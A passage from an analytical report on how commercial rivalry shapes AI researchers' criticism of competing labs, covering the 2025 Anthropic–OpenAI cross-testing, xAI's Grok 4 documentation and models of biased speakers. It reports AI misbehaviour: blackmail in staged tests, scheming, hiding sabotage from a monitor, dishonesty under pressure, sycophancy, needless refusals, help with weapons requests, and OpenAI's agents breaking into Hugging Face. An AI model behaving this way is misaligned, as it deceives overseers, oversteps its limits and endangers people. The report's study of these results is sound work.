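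If Amodei was right in every detail, the result would show that DeepSeek had not trained the model to refuse such questions, or had done it badly. It would not show whether DeepSeek had checked what information about biological weapons the model contained. It also would not settle the question of DeepSeek's safety culture. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment, so DeepSeek may have concluded that refusals were not worth much effort. A critic could reasonably argue that a company that cannot recall its model ought to take more care over what information it contains, but would need to know what DeepSeek did before release.

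### People who have changed employers

Someone who has worked for the competitor can answer questions that testing a model cannot, such as whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Anthropic has plenty of such people. Its founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that about eight people move from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moves the other way. That figure is best treated as rough, but if it is anywhere near right, Anthropic's staff know far more about life at OpenAI than OpenAI's staff know about Anthropic, and much of what they know comes from people who chose to leave.

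Little of this knowledge reaches the public in a form anyone can check. A researcher who learns from a new colleague how a competitor handles its launches often cannot repeat it publicly, because the colleague may still owe the old employer confidentiality. He may then criticize the competitor with more confidence than his published evidence justifies, and readers cannot tell whether he is relying on inside knowledge or gossip.

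Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. As a former employee of both, he was not criticizing a rival. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his comparison. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

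Coxon could observe such attitudes every day, which no outside rival can do. He was less well placed to judge safety testing. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A former colleague there described him as a "normal researcher" with concerns typical of the field. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to safety research only a week before he resigned.

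His criticism was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His alarm about Anthropic's conduct was therefore a prediction, and what he had seen there was fairly reassuring. His fear was as much about the technology as about either employer. He told NPR, in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), that it came from seeing at first hand how fast AI systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely.

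Coxon had more than two years to form a view of OpenAI, but he must have left by about May, since he had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and the company paused some of its training in response. A company can rewrite its launch procedures in a week, and a former employee's account of them can go out of date just as fast. Staff attitudes probably change more slowly, though Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, can hardly speak for its culture now. Coxon's view of Anthropic was more recent, but he had gone there because of its reputation for safety, and four months is not long enough to watch many decisions from start to finish.

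Some insiders backed Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff understand the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees at AI companies are more worried. The OpenAI half of Coxon's comparison has less support and at least one counterexample. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents for misbehavior at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together, according to the Free Press Journal. However, someone in that job may not be typical of OpenAI's staff.

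Coxon would be hard to accuse of favouring either side, since he still held shares in OpenAI and left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested. 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) describes a question-and-answer session on X a week later, in which he criticized Anthropic's leaders more sharply. He said that they had largely started the latest race towards AI that builds its own successors, because they believed the race was inevitable, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video tool Sora to keep up. His comparison suggests that a company's staff can take danger very seriously while the company behaves much like its competitors. If so, even an accurate report of what a rival's staff believe is a poor guide to what the rival will do.

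### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. These tests examine whether a model behaves as it should, not how capable it is. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported results for its own models, and both published on 27 August.

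The testers accessed the models through the companies' APIs, which programmers use, so the results do not describe the ChatGPT or Claude apps with their extra instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have blocked the other's test requests, which a competitor working alone could not have arranged. This gave both companies a clearer view of the models themselves.

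Anthropic mostly put the models into long simulated situations, with one copy of Claude playing the user and another scoring the behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models follow their operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, resist jailbreaks, and avoid making up facts. It also tested for scheming, which here means taking a forbidden action under pressure and possibly lying about it afterwards.

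| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with clearly harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a version modified for those models |
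| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more errors |
| Scheming, 13 settings with 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic's findings on misuse were the most serious. With a system prompt that encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and shopping for nuclear materials. A simple request was usually enough, though the models occasionally needed several tries or a flimsy excuse. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more and often required a more elaborate pretext. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In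 the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, which was especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

Neither report reads like an attack on a competitor. Anthropic judged o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better, and wrote that Claude models were more successful than OpenAI's at hiding sabotage from a monitor. OpenAI reported that Claude did best at following the operator's instructions over the user's. The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. Each also knew that the other was about to report on its models, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps to be gentle.

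Some of the first numbers were misleading, which is a reason to be cautious about a rival's private tests. On OpenAI's main jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. Someone who had quoted the raw scores in an interview would have unfairly criticized Anthropic without knowing it.

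Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's models. It had them use tools through a text-based method it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. In the sabotage test, Anthropic could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. It attributed most of Claude's apparent lead in sabotage to differences in how well the models could work under those conditions.

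Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with the model, and it described its choice of 250 starting scenarios as fairly arbitrary. OpenAI designed almost all of its scheming tests around the weaknesses of its own smaller reasoning models. These tests show what a model might do in situations designed to provoke misbehavior, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

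Both companies called the exercise a pilot. OpenAI wrote about using common standards to make "future iterations" easier, and said government testing bodies would be especially useful for that. Anthropic was less enthusiastic about repeating the exercise. Coordinated testing takes a lot of organising, and the company expected it to remain a small part of its safety work. It thought publishing its test materials for anyone to use would achieve more.

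The exercise partly made up for the missing system card for GPT-4.1. Four months after the release, the public could read a competitor's account of how readily the model helped with dangerous requests. The account did not cover whether GPT-4.1 had crossed OpenAI's own risk thresholds, because Anthropic had not tested for that. Anthropic's researchers also could not learn from the model whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the same behaviour before the launch, or whether that person could have stopped the launch.

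## How competition shapes what researchers say about rivals

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each expected a report in return, but a researcher who criticizes a competitor on X has no such expectation. Even if he is sincere, competition can influence which company he criticizes, which facts he leaves out, when he posts, and how strongly he words his criticism. It can also influence what he believes about the competitor.

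### What the critic has at stake

A critic has a competitive motive if he or his employer would gain from the rival losing customers, staff, investors or political standing. The most obvious gain is financial, since AI researchers often own shares in their employers. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026). Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. By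 August 2026, OpenAI was also heading towards a share offering. When Marks and Barak criticized xAI in July 2025, both of their employers were still private.

Researchers who own stock in their employer stand to gain little money from any single post, though. If a researcher owns $5 million of stock and his complaint about a competitor raises his employer's value by a hundredth of one percent, which is a generous estimate, he gains $500. Hardly anyone would risk a professional reputation for that. Wealth more plausibly influences researchers slowly, by giving those whose savings depend on a company a lasting reason to think well of it and less well of its competitors.

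AI labs also compete for researchers. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping Anthropic attract them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He put it more bluntly in a 2024 interview, quoted in Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, saying that after five such messages, "the other company gets really sick of it".

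These messages are private, but they show how talk about safety can serve a purpose besides informing people. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly likes the practice but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite safety because Anthropic likes to hear it, which would mislead the companies they reject about how much safety matters to recruits. A researcher who publicly calls a competitor reckless may likewise please current colleagues and impress future ones, even without intending to.

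Regulation also affects companies unequally. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside evaluators inside each company, and speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Such a law would burden a company less if it already did most of what the law required, so a researcher who complains about a rival's missing safety tests is also arguing for a law that would burden the rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's lobbying gets it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. He also writes that Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". If that succeeds, any lab that criticizes a rival's safety will partly be promoting its own products.

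### Target, omissions, timing and wording

xAI was a fair target in July 2025, because it had published nothing about Grok 4's safety while Google and OpenAI had at least uneven records. It was also a convenient one. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so nobody at Barak's company would have minded his criticizing xAI. A researcher risks more by criticizing a company where his friends work or where he might want a job. One post cannot tell an outsider why the critic chose this company. It is more useful to look at whether he complained when a company he likes did the same thing.

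Omissions are easier to spot. Barak was describing general practice when he left GPT-4.1 out of his remark about model cards, and he may not have thought of the exception. But the omission made his employer look better, and it made the difference between xAI and the other labs look clearer than it was.

Both men posted while Grok's antisemitic posts were still in the news. A simple explanation for the timing is that xAI released Grok 4 that week. The two failures were separate, but readers were bound to judge a missing document more harshly after reading about a chatbot praising Hitler. The timing of executives' statements is also hard to interpret. Landymore (2026) points out in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on superintelligent AI on 30 November 2026, only hours after Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. Altman's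 post looks like a reply, but that day was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and he may have planned the post for weeks.

Adjectives leave the most room for bias, because nobody has agreed what they mean. Marks wrote that Google and OpenAI "have issues" and that xAI was "reckless". There was a real difference, since Google and OpenAI had published something and xAI had not. But the writer decides how large a difference justifies the stronger word, and a writer who dislikes the company will accept a smaller one. Haste makes this bias worse. In March 2026, Amodei apologised for the tone of a memo that attacked OpenAI, saying that he had written it within hours and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Fortune, 2026).

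A reader can correct for much of this by crossing out the adjectives, checking the facts that remain and looking up how other companies behaved.

### What restrains a critic

Marks and Barak posted under their own names in a small profession where people often change employers. If either had invented something about xAI's publications, xAI could have embarrassed him with a link, and future colleagues would have remembered. False claims are therefore dangerous to make when people can check them. Claims about a lab's culture carry much less of this risk, because nobody can prove that a company cares by posting a link.

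Researchers also have a reason to want their competitors to be careful, because an accident at one company hurts the others. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 frightened the whole industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training, according to Fortune (2026). More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that month asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) took the letter as a sign that staff at rival labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry.

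This shared danger makes it more believable that Barak did not want Grok to fail, but he may still have been unfair. A researcher who fears a public backlash against AI also has a reason to present the worst company as an exception and his own as normal.

Staff sometimes take a competitor's side. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget printed the demands in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A simple commercial motive would not predict this, because the signatories were helping a competitor keep its standing in a dispute with a very large customer.

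Reputation and the fear of refutation affect what critics say more than what they believe. A former Anthropic researcher has argued that competition distorts belief as well.

### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how people inside one company come to think about the others. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built internal research tools, and quit about three months before he published the letter. He was therefore writing as a former employee, not as a rival. He dates the letter 26 November and an update 1 December, which press reports gave as the letter's publication date.

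Zarkesh begins with a belief he once held and still calls sincere, that the world would be better off if the people building the most powerful AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. On this view, if Anthropic's staff are those people, keeping Anthropic ahead is good for the world, and bending a safety principle that would slow the company down becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh says that Anthropic set a disturbingly high bar for any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, the company first doubted whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He lists Anthropic's former commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

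Zarkesh argues that a large part of Anthropic's case for pushing ahead is that it does not trust anyone else to lead, so the case would weaken if OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy. He therefore thinks the company has an "institutional incentive" to stay pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. No manager has to order this pessimism, because many employees joined to do good and would find it very painful to conclude that their work was harmful. A low opinion of OpenAI protects them from that conclusion, since, in his words, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

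Zarkesh includes himself, writing that he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left Anthropic, partly because he was surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases. While he worked there, he described the culture as a "hive mind", according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a Business Insider report. He says that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, and that he was frightened at the time because OpenAI seemed careless about some risks. He now calls his old attitude to Altman "far too cynical" (quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026).

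He concludes from this that Anthropic has sped up the race by improving its own models and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that it has helped Chinese developers, who train models on its models' output. He also thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and of China have held back cooperation. Anthropic hopes to lead by example, but he objects that this is hard to do with people you have alienated. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and he urges his former colleagues to meet more people outside the company. He also gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its research and for sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

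Zarkesh is one witness, and his new opinion may be just as subject to influence as his old one. He formed it during hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and people at other labs, some of whom had their own reasons to think badly of Anthropic. He also had to explain to himself why he had quit, and people can't reliably tell through introspection why they used to believe something.

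He has some support from Coxon, who had already described the same distrust of rivals among Anthropic's staff when he resigned in September. That is good evidence that the belief is common at Anthropic, but Coxon did not say it was biased. The belief could be correct even if staff have a motive to hold it, since OpenAI's agents did break into another company.

Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 reports a reply from Anthropic.

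If Zarkesh is right, outsiders should be most careful when Anthropic staff criticize OpenAI, the competitor that matters most to Anthropic's self-image. Marks's posts about Grok 4 don't fit this pattern very well, because he treated OpenAI mildly and used strong language only about xAI.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Zarkesh gives one example of a safety step that he thinks deserves more trust. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes figures on pretraining that AI companies normally guard closely. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so a lower figure is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came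 next. Pachocki calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

OpenAI published the figure for 13 models, measured on one fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI says models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

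Zarkesh calls the post "a true olive branch" because OpenAI gave up a secret without a promise that its competitors would do the same. Pachocki admits that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage. On this view, the post is close to a statement against interest, one that disadvantages the speaker or the speaker's employer and is therefore harder to explain as self-serving.

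A competitor could just as easily read it as strategy. Pachocki wants the industry to use perplexity to set limits on development, and a company that proposes a measure already knows how its own models score on it. Figures showing progress becoming seven times faster would also interest investors. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, because the test sample is OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zarkesh concedes much of this, saying that OpenAI may well expect to benefit from a limit based on perplexity and that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

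The two readings are compatible, and the fact that OpenAI published the figures gives little reason to prefer either. Outsiders could learn more from what OpenAI does later, for example whether it keeps publishing when the numbers look bad for it or when competitors refuse to join in. In the meantime, the figures are useful whatever the motive was, and Zarkesh is right that "this may suit OpenAI" is a poor reason to ignore them. His complaint that Amodei dismissed the disclosure in a single sentence of his 30 November essay is less convincing, because Amodei was writing mainly about legislation and the disclosure was eight days old.

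Outsiders are just as suspicious of Anthropic's own safety steps. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* discusses the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model and says that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Even so, the post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a sensible way to assess an interested party's claims, because it relies on statements that would be risky to falsify and doesn't require judging the party's sincerity.

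### Two economic models of interested speakers

Economists have found that how much listeners can learn from people with a stake in the answer depends mainly on whether the listeners can verify what they are told. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled advice that takes no effort to give, carries no penalty and cannot be checked. To apply their standard example to AI companies, let a rival's carelessness be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The critic knows the number, and readers want to learn it. The critic wants readers to believe it is higher than it really is by some amount *b*, and readers know this.

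The critic can't credibly announce the exact number, because readers know he would inflate it if they believed him. He can only use words that each cover a range of values. The most words he can use is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.05, there are three words, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. If *b* is 0.1, there are two, divided at 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, there is only one, and readers learn nothing from what he says.

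So a critic with a modest bias is still worth hearing, but such a critic uses harsher words for wider ranges of conduct. With *b* at 0.05, the harshest word covers more than half the scale and the mildest about an eighth. Readers therefore learn less about how bad the conduct was from a rival's "reckless" than from a rival's "a few problems".

Real critics differ from the one in the model. Marks and Barak did not know how careful xAI was, and readers did not know how biased either man was, so their adjectives are less informative than the model's arithmetic suggests. But a false accusation does some damage to a researcher's reputation, which makes his criticism more informative. The model also assumes that the critic knows the truth and shades it. Zarkesh describes people who report exactly what they believe after competition has already biased those beliefs, so deciding that they are sincere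 does not help a reader.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied the opposite case, where people can hide facts but cannot state false ones. They showed that a sceptical listener may then learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose a company's safety results could be excellent, good, fair or poor. A company with excellent results publishes them. Readers conclude that a silent company does not have excellent results, so a company with good results publishes too. By the same reasoning, a company with fair results also publishes, and only companies with poor results stay silent.

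If Hendrycks was right that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, a sceptical reader in July 2025 would have suspected that the results were unimpressive, because xAI had not published them. But that inference holds only if readers know that the company has results, publishing them has little downside, and silence hurts the company. xAI may have thought that its customers did not care, in which case it had no reason to publish even good results.

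Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition can protect less shrewd listeners. These listeners need only believe what the parties prove, as long as, for every mistake they might make, someone who knows the facts would gain from correcting it and can prove the correction. Researchers at rival labs meet these conditions when they argue about published documents. Marks could point out that a system card was missing, and xAI could have produced one if it had it. The researchers don't meet the conditions when they argue about internal testing. Only xAI knew the facts about its tests, so Anthropic couldn't expose bad ones even though it had an interest in doing so. Neither lab could have proved much about culture, even if it knew the facts.

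Competition also fails to expose faults that all the companies share. If every developer's tests are weak in the same way, none of them gains by saying so about a rival. An independent reviewer working for the Future of Life Institute faulted the testing of even the three best companies. Executives do sometimes admit a common weakness. Amodei wrote that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights. He was arguing that Anthropic and other companies should accept outside evaluators. Criticism by rivals is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether the best one is good enough.

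### Speaking against interest and admitting a conflict

People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students statements by either a criminal or a respected official, arguing that courts and prosecutors should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him, but did about as well as the official when he argued for more.

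Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, looked at why this happens. Their participants read a speaker's argument for protecting the environment in a dispute over a company's pollution. Some first learned that the speaker favoured business or was addressing people who did, and others learned that he or his audience favoured environmental protection. The speaker persuaded more people, and seemed less biased, when he contradicted their expectations. Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect. With a knowledge bias, the speaker's background has given him a distorted picture of the facts. With a reporting bias, he knows the facts but won't say them to this audience. Zarkesh is accusing his former colleagues of knowledge bias, whereas people who suspect a rival's motives usually have reporting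 bias in mind.

Both experiments measured persuasion but did not test whether speakers who argue against their interest are more often right. A calculating speaker could make a small concession to win trust for a large accusation.

Marks works for Anthropic, which competes with Google and OpenAI, so his concession that they "have issues" was not a statement against his employer's interest. But he also credited them with doing at least some testing and documentation, which an Anthropic employee who only wanted to help his company could have left out. Because that credit went slightly against his employer's interest, it makes his comparison with xAI somewhat more believable. Barak similarly credited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with publishing model cards. His criticism of xAI was in line with OpenAI's interest, so he could not gain credibility from it as the criminal did from his argument.

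Barak did disclose his conflict of interest, and it is natural to trust him more for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, give a reason to be careful. They asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. The experimenters paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and in one version they told the guesser that the adviser wanted a high guess. The average amounts were roughly these:

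| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14 |
| A high guess, without the guesser knowing | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with the guesser knowing | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advice about $4 worse. Guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they were worse off than without the disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers may have raised their figures because they expected guessers to discount them, or because they felt that the warning had freed them from the duty to be impartial.

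Barak's position was different because anyone could find out that he worked at OpenAI, no experimenter was paying him according to what readers believed, and readers could check much of what he said. Nothing in his thread shows that disclosing his job led him to exaggerate. But the experiment does show that disclosure is no substitute for checking. "It's not about competition" was his opinion of his own motives, and he could have written it just as easily if it had been false or he had deceived himself. His disclosure should not make readers more willing to accept "completely irresponsible."

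Either man could easily have offered a stronger sign of good faith. Barak could have mentioned GPT-4.1 when he listed the companies that publish model cards, and Marks could have named something that Anthropic had done badly.

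## What later evidence showed about xAI

On 20 August 2025, just over five weeks after Marks and Barak posted, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a finished version of its safety framework. Later evidence includes cards for subsequent models, a scandal over sexualised images, and accounts from former employees. xAI has improved a good deal in what it publishes, but much less clearly in how its products behave and how its staff treat risk.

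### The August 2025 documents

The Grok 4 model card was xAI's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In the card, xAI reported testing whether Grok 4 would help with crimes. It also reported tests for lying, flattery, political bias, and knowledge that could help someone build weapons or break into computers.

For the first group, xAI wrote thousands of requests with obvious criminal intent, translated them into several languages, and had another model grade the answers. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. It did worse as an agent, carrying out 14% of the malicious tasks on a public benchmark.

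These figures differ sharply from the LessWrong user's results in July, when Grok 4 complied with every dangerous request in the post. xAI tested the version that customers had in August, which had a refusal policy in its system prompt and filters on user input. xAI may have added or improved both after July. Its test requests also showed clear criminal intent, while most of the LessWrong user's did not, so a model that refuses only when criminal intent is clear would pass xAI's test and fail the LessWrong user's.

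Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, and its catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Grok 4*, describes the model less favorably than xAI's card does. Microsoft found in its own evaluations that the model was "less aligned" than others it offers this way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is not a neutral judge, but its warning is more believable because it was about a product it wanted to sell.

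xAI removed the safeguards to measure dangerous knowledge. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22.1% for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said that it had installed filters for biological and chemical weapons topics because of these results.

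In July, Marks wondered whether xAI's results would have warranted additional safeguards, and according to xAI they did. The card includes no dates for the tests or the filters, but the LessWrong user found only crude keyword filters on 15 July. So customers probably had a model with expert-level virology knowledge for at least several days before the filters worked properly.

The card also has gaps. xAI did not test for help with nuclear or radiological weapons, reasoning that governments already restrict the information and materials. It reported no test of emotional dependence and did not mention Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions. It relied partly on third-party testers to assess hacking and did not name them.

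Marks's "xAI does not" stopped being true of documentation on 20 August, when xAI published the Grok 4 model card. It is harder to say whether it had ever been true of testing. Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, had insisted in July that the company ran dangerous-capability evaluations, and the card makes this more plausible. Its reference list names him as a co-author of three of the benchmarks, including the virology test, so he had suitable tests available before Grok 4 came out. But xAI did not claim in the card to have run them before the release. A month later, it wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated that smaller model "prior to release". The difference in wording is slight evidence that xAI ran at least some of Grok 4's tests after the release.

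Barak's doubt about safety training also remains open. The Grok 4 card mentioned "our safety training" without describing it, and credited much of the model's good behaviour to the system prompt. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", and that it was still developing training methods. A company with an extensive safety training programme would probably have described it there. xAI's later *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) said that the company trained the model on examples of good responses to harmful and harmless requests. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) said that it had added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to help the model distinguish between the two kinds of request.

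The framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time on MASK, so it passed, but only because xAI's limit allows dishonesty in nearly half of cases. Readers cannot check whether it met the first condition, because xAI's model card does not report a separate result for the SecureBio questions.

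AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger of a powerful model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It concluded that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophic risks. This is a claim about xAI's culture, but it has better support than most such claims because it rests on xAI's own account of its plans. xAI also reserved the right to release a model when it thought the benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark found, and said only that it "may" publish information about how well it was following the framework.

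xAI also wrote that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world use. It did so six weeks after Grok had called itself MechaHitler. The company described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff could watch the public conversations and respond rapidly. In July it had taken them more than 16 hours. The framework does contain one useful promise about culture, which is that employees may report breaches anonymously and that xAI will protect them from retaliation.

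### Cards for later models

xAI has published cards for most of its prominent models since then, but not always on time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business now trades as SpaceXAI.

| Model | Release | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
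| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None mentioned in the announcement |

The March date comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a blog post by the training company AI CERTs, so the four-week gap for Grok 4.20 is less certain than the others. xAI may also have posted an earlier version of that model card. The delay for Grok 4.5 is better documented. Axios reported the launch on 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted at the time that it had no model card. The card appeared six days after the launch.

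xAI's six-day delay with Grok 4.5 would have been unremarkable in 2025, but by July 2026 California's SB 53 required a transparency report by the release date. Unless xAI published one in another form, it seems to have missed a legal deadline. Researchers at competing labs had criticized it for the same omission a year earlier.

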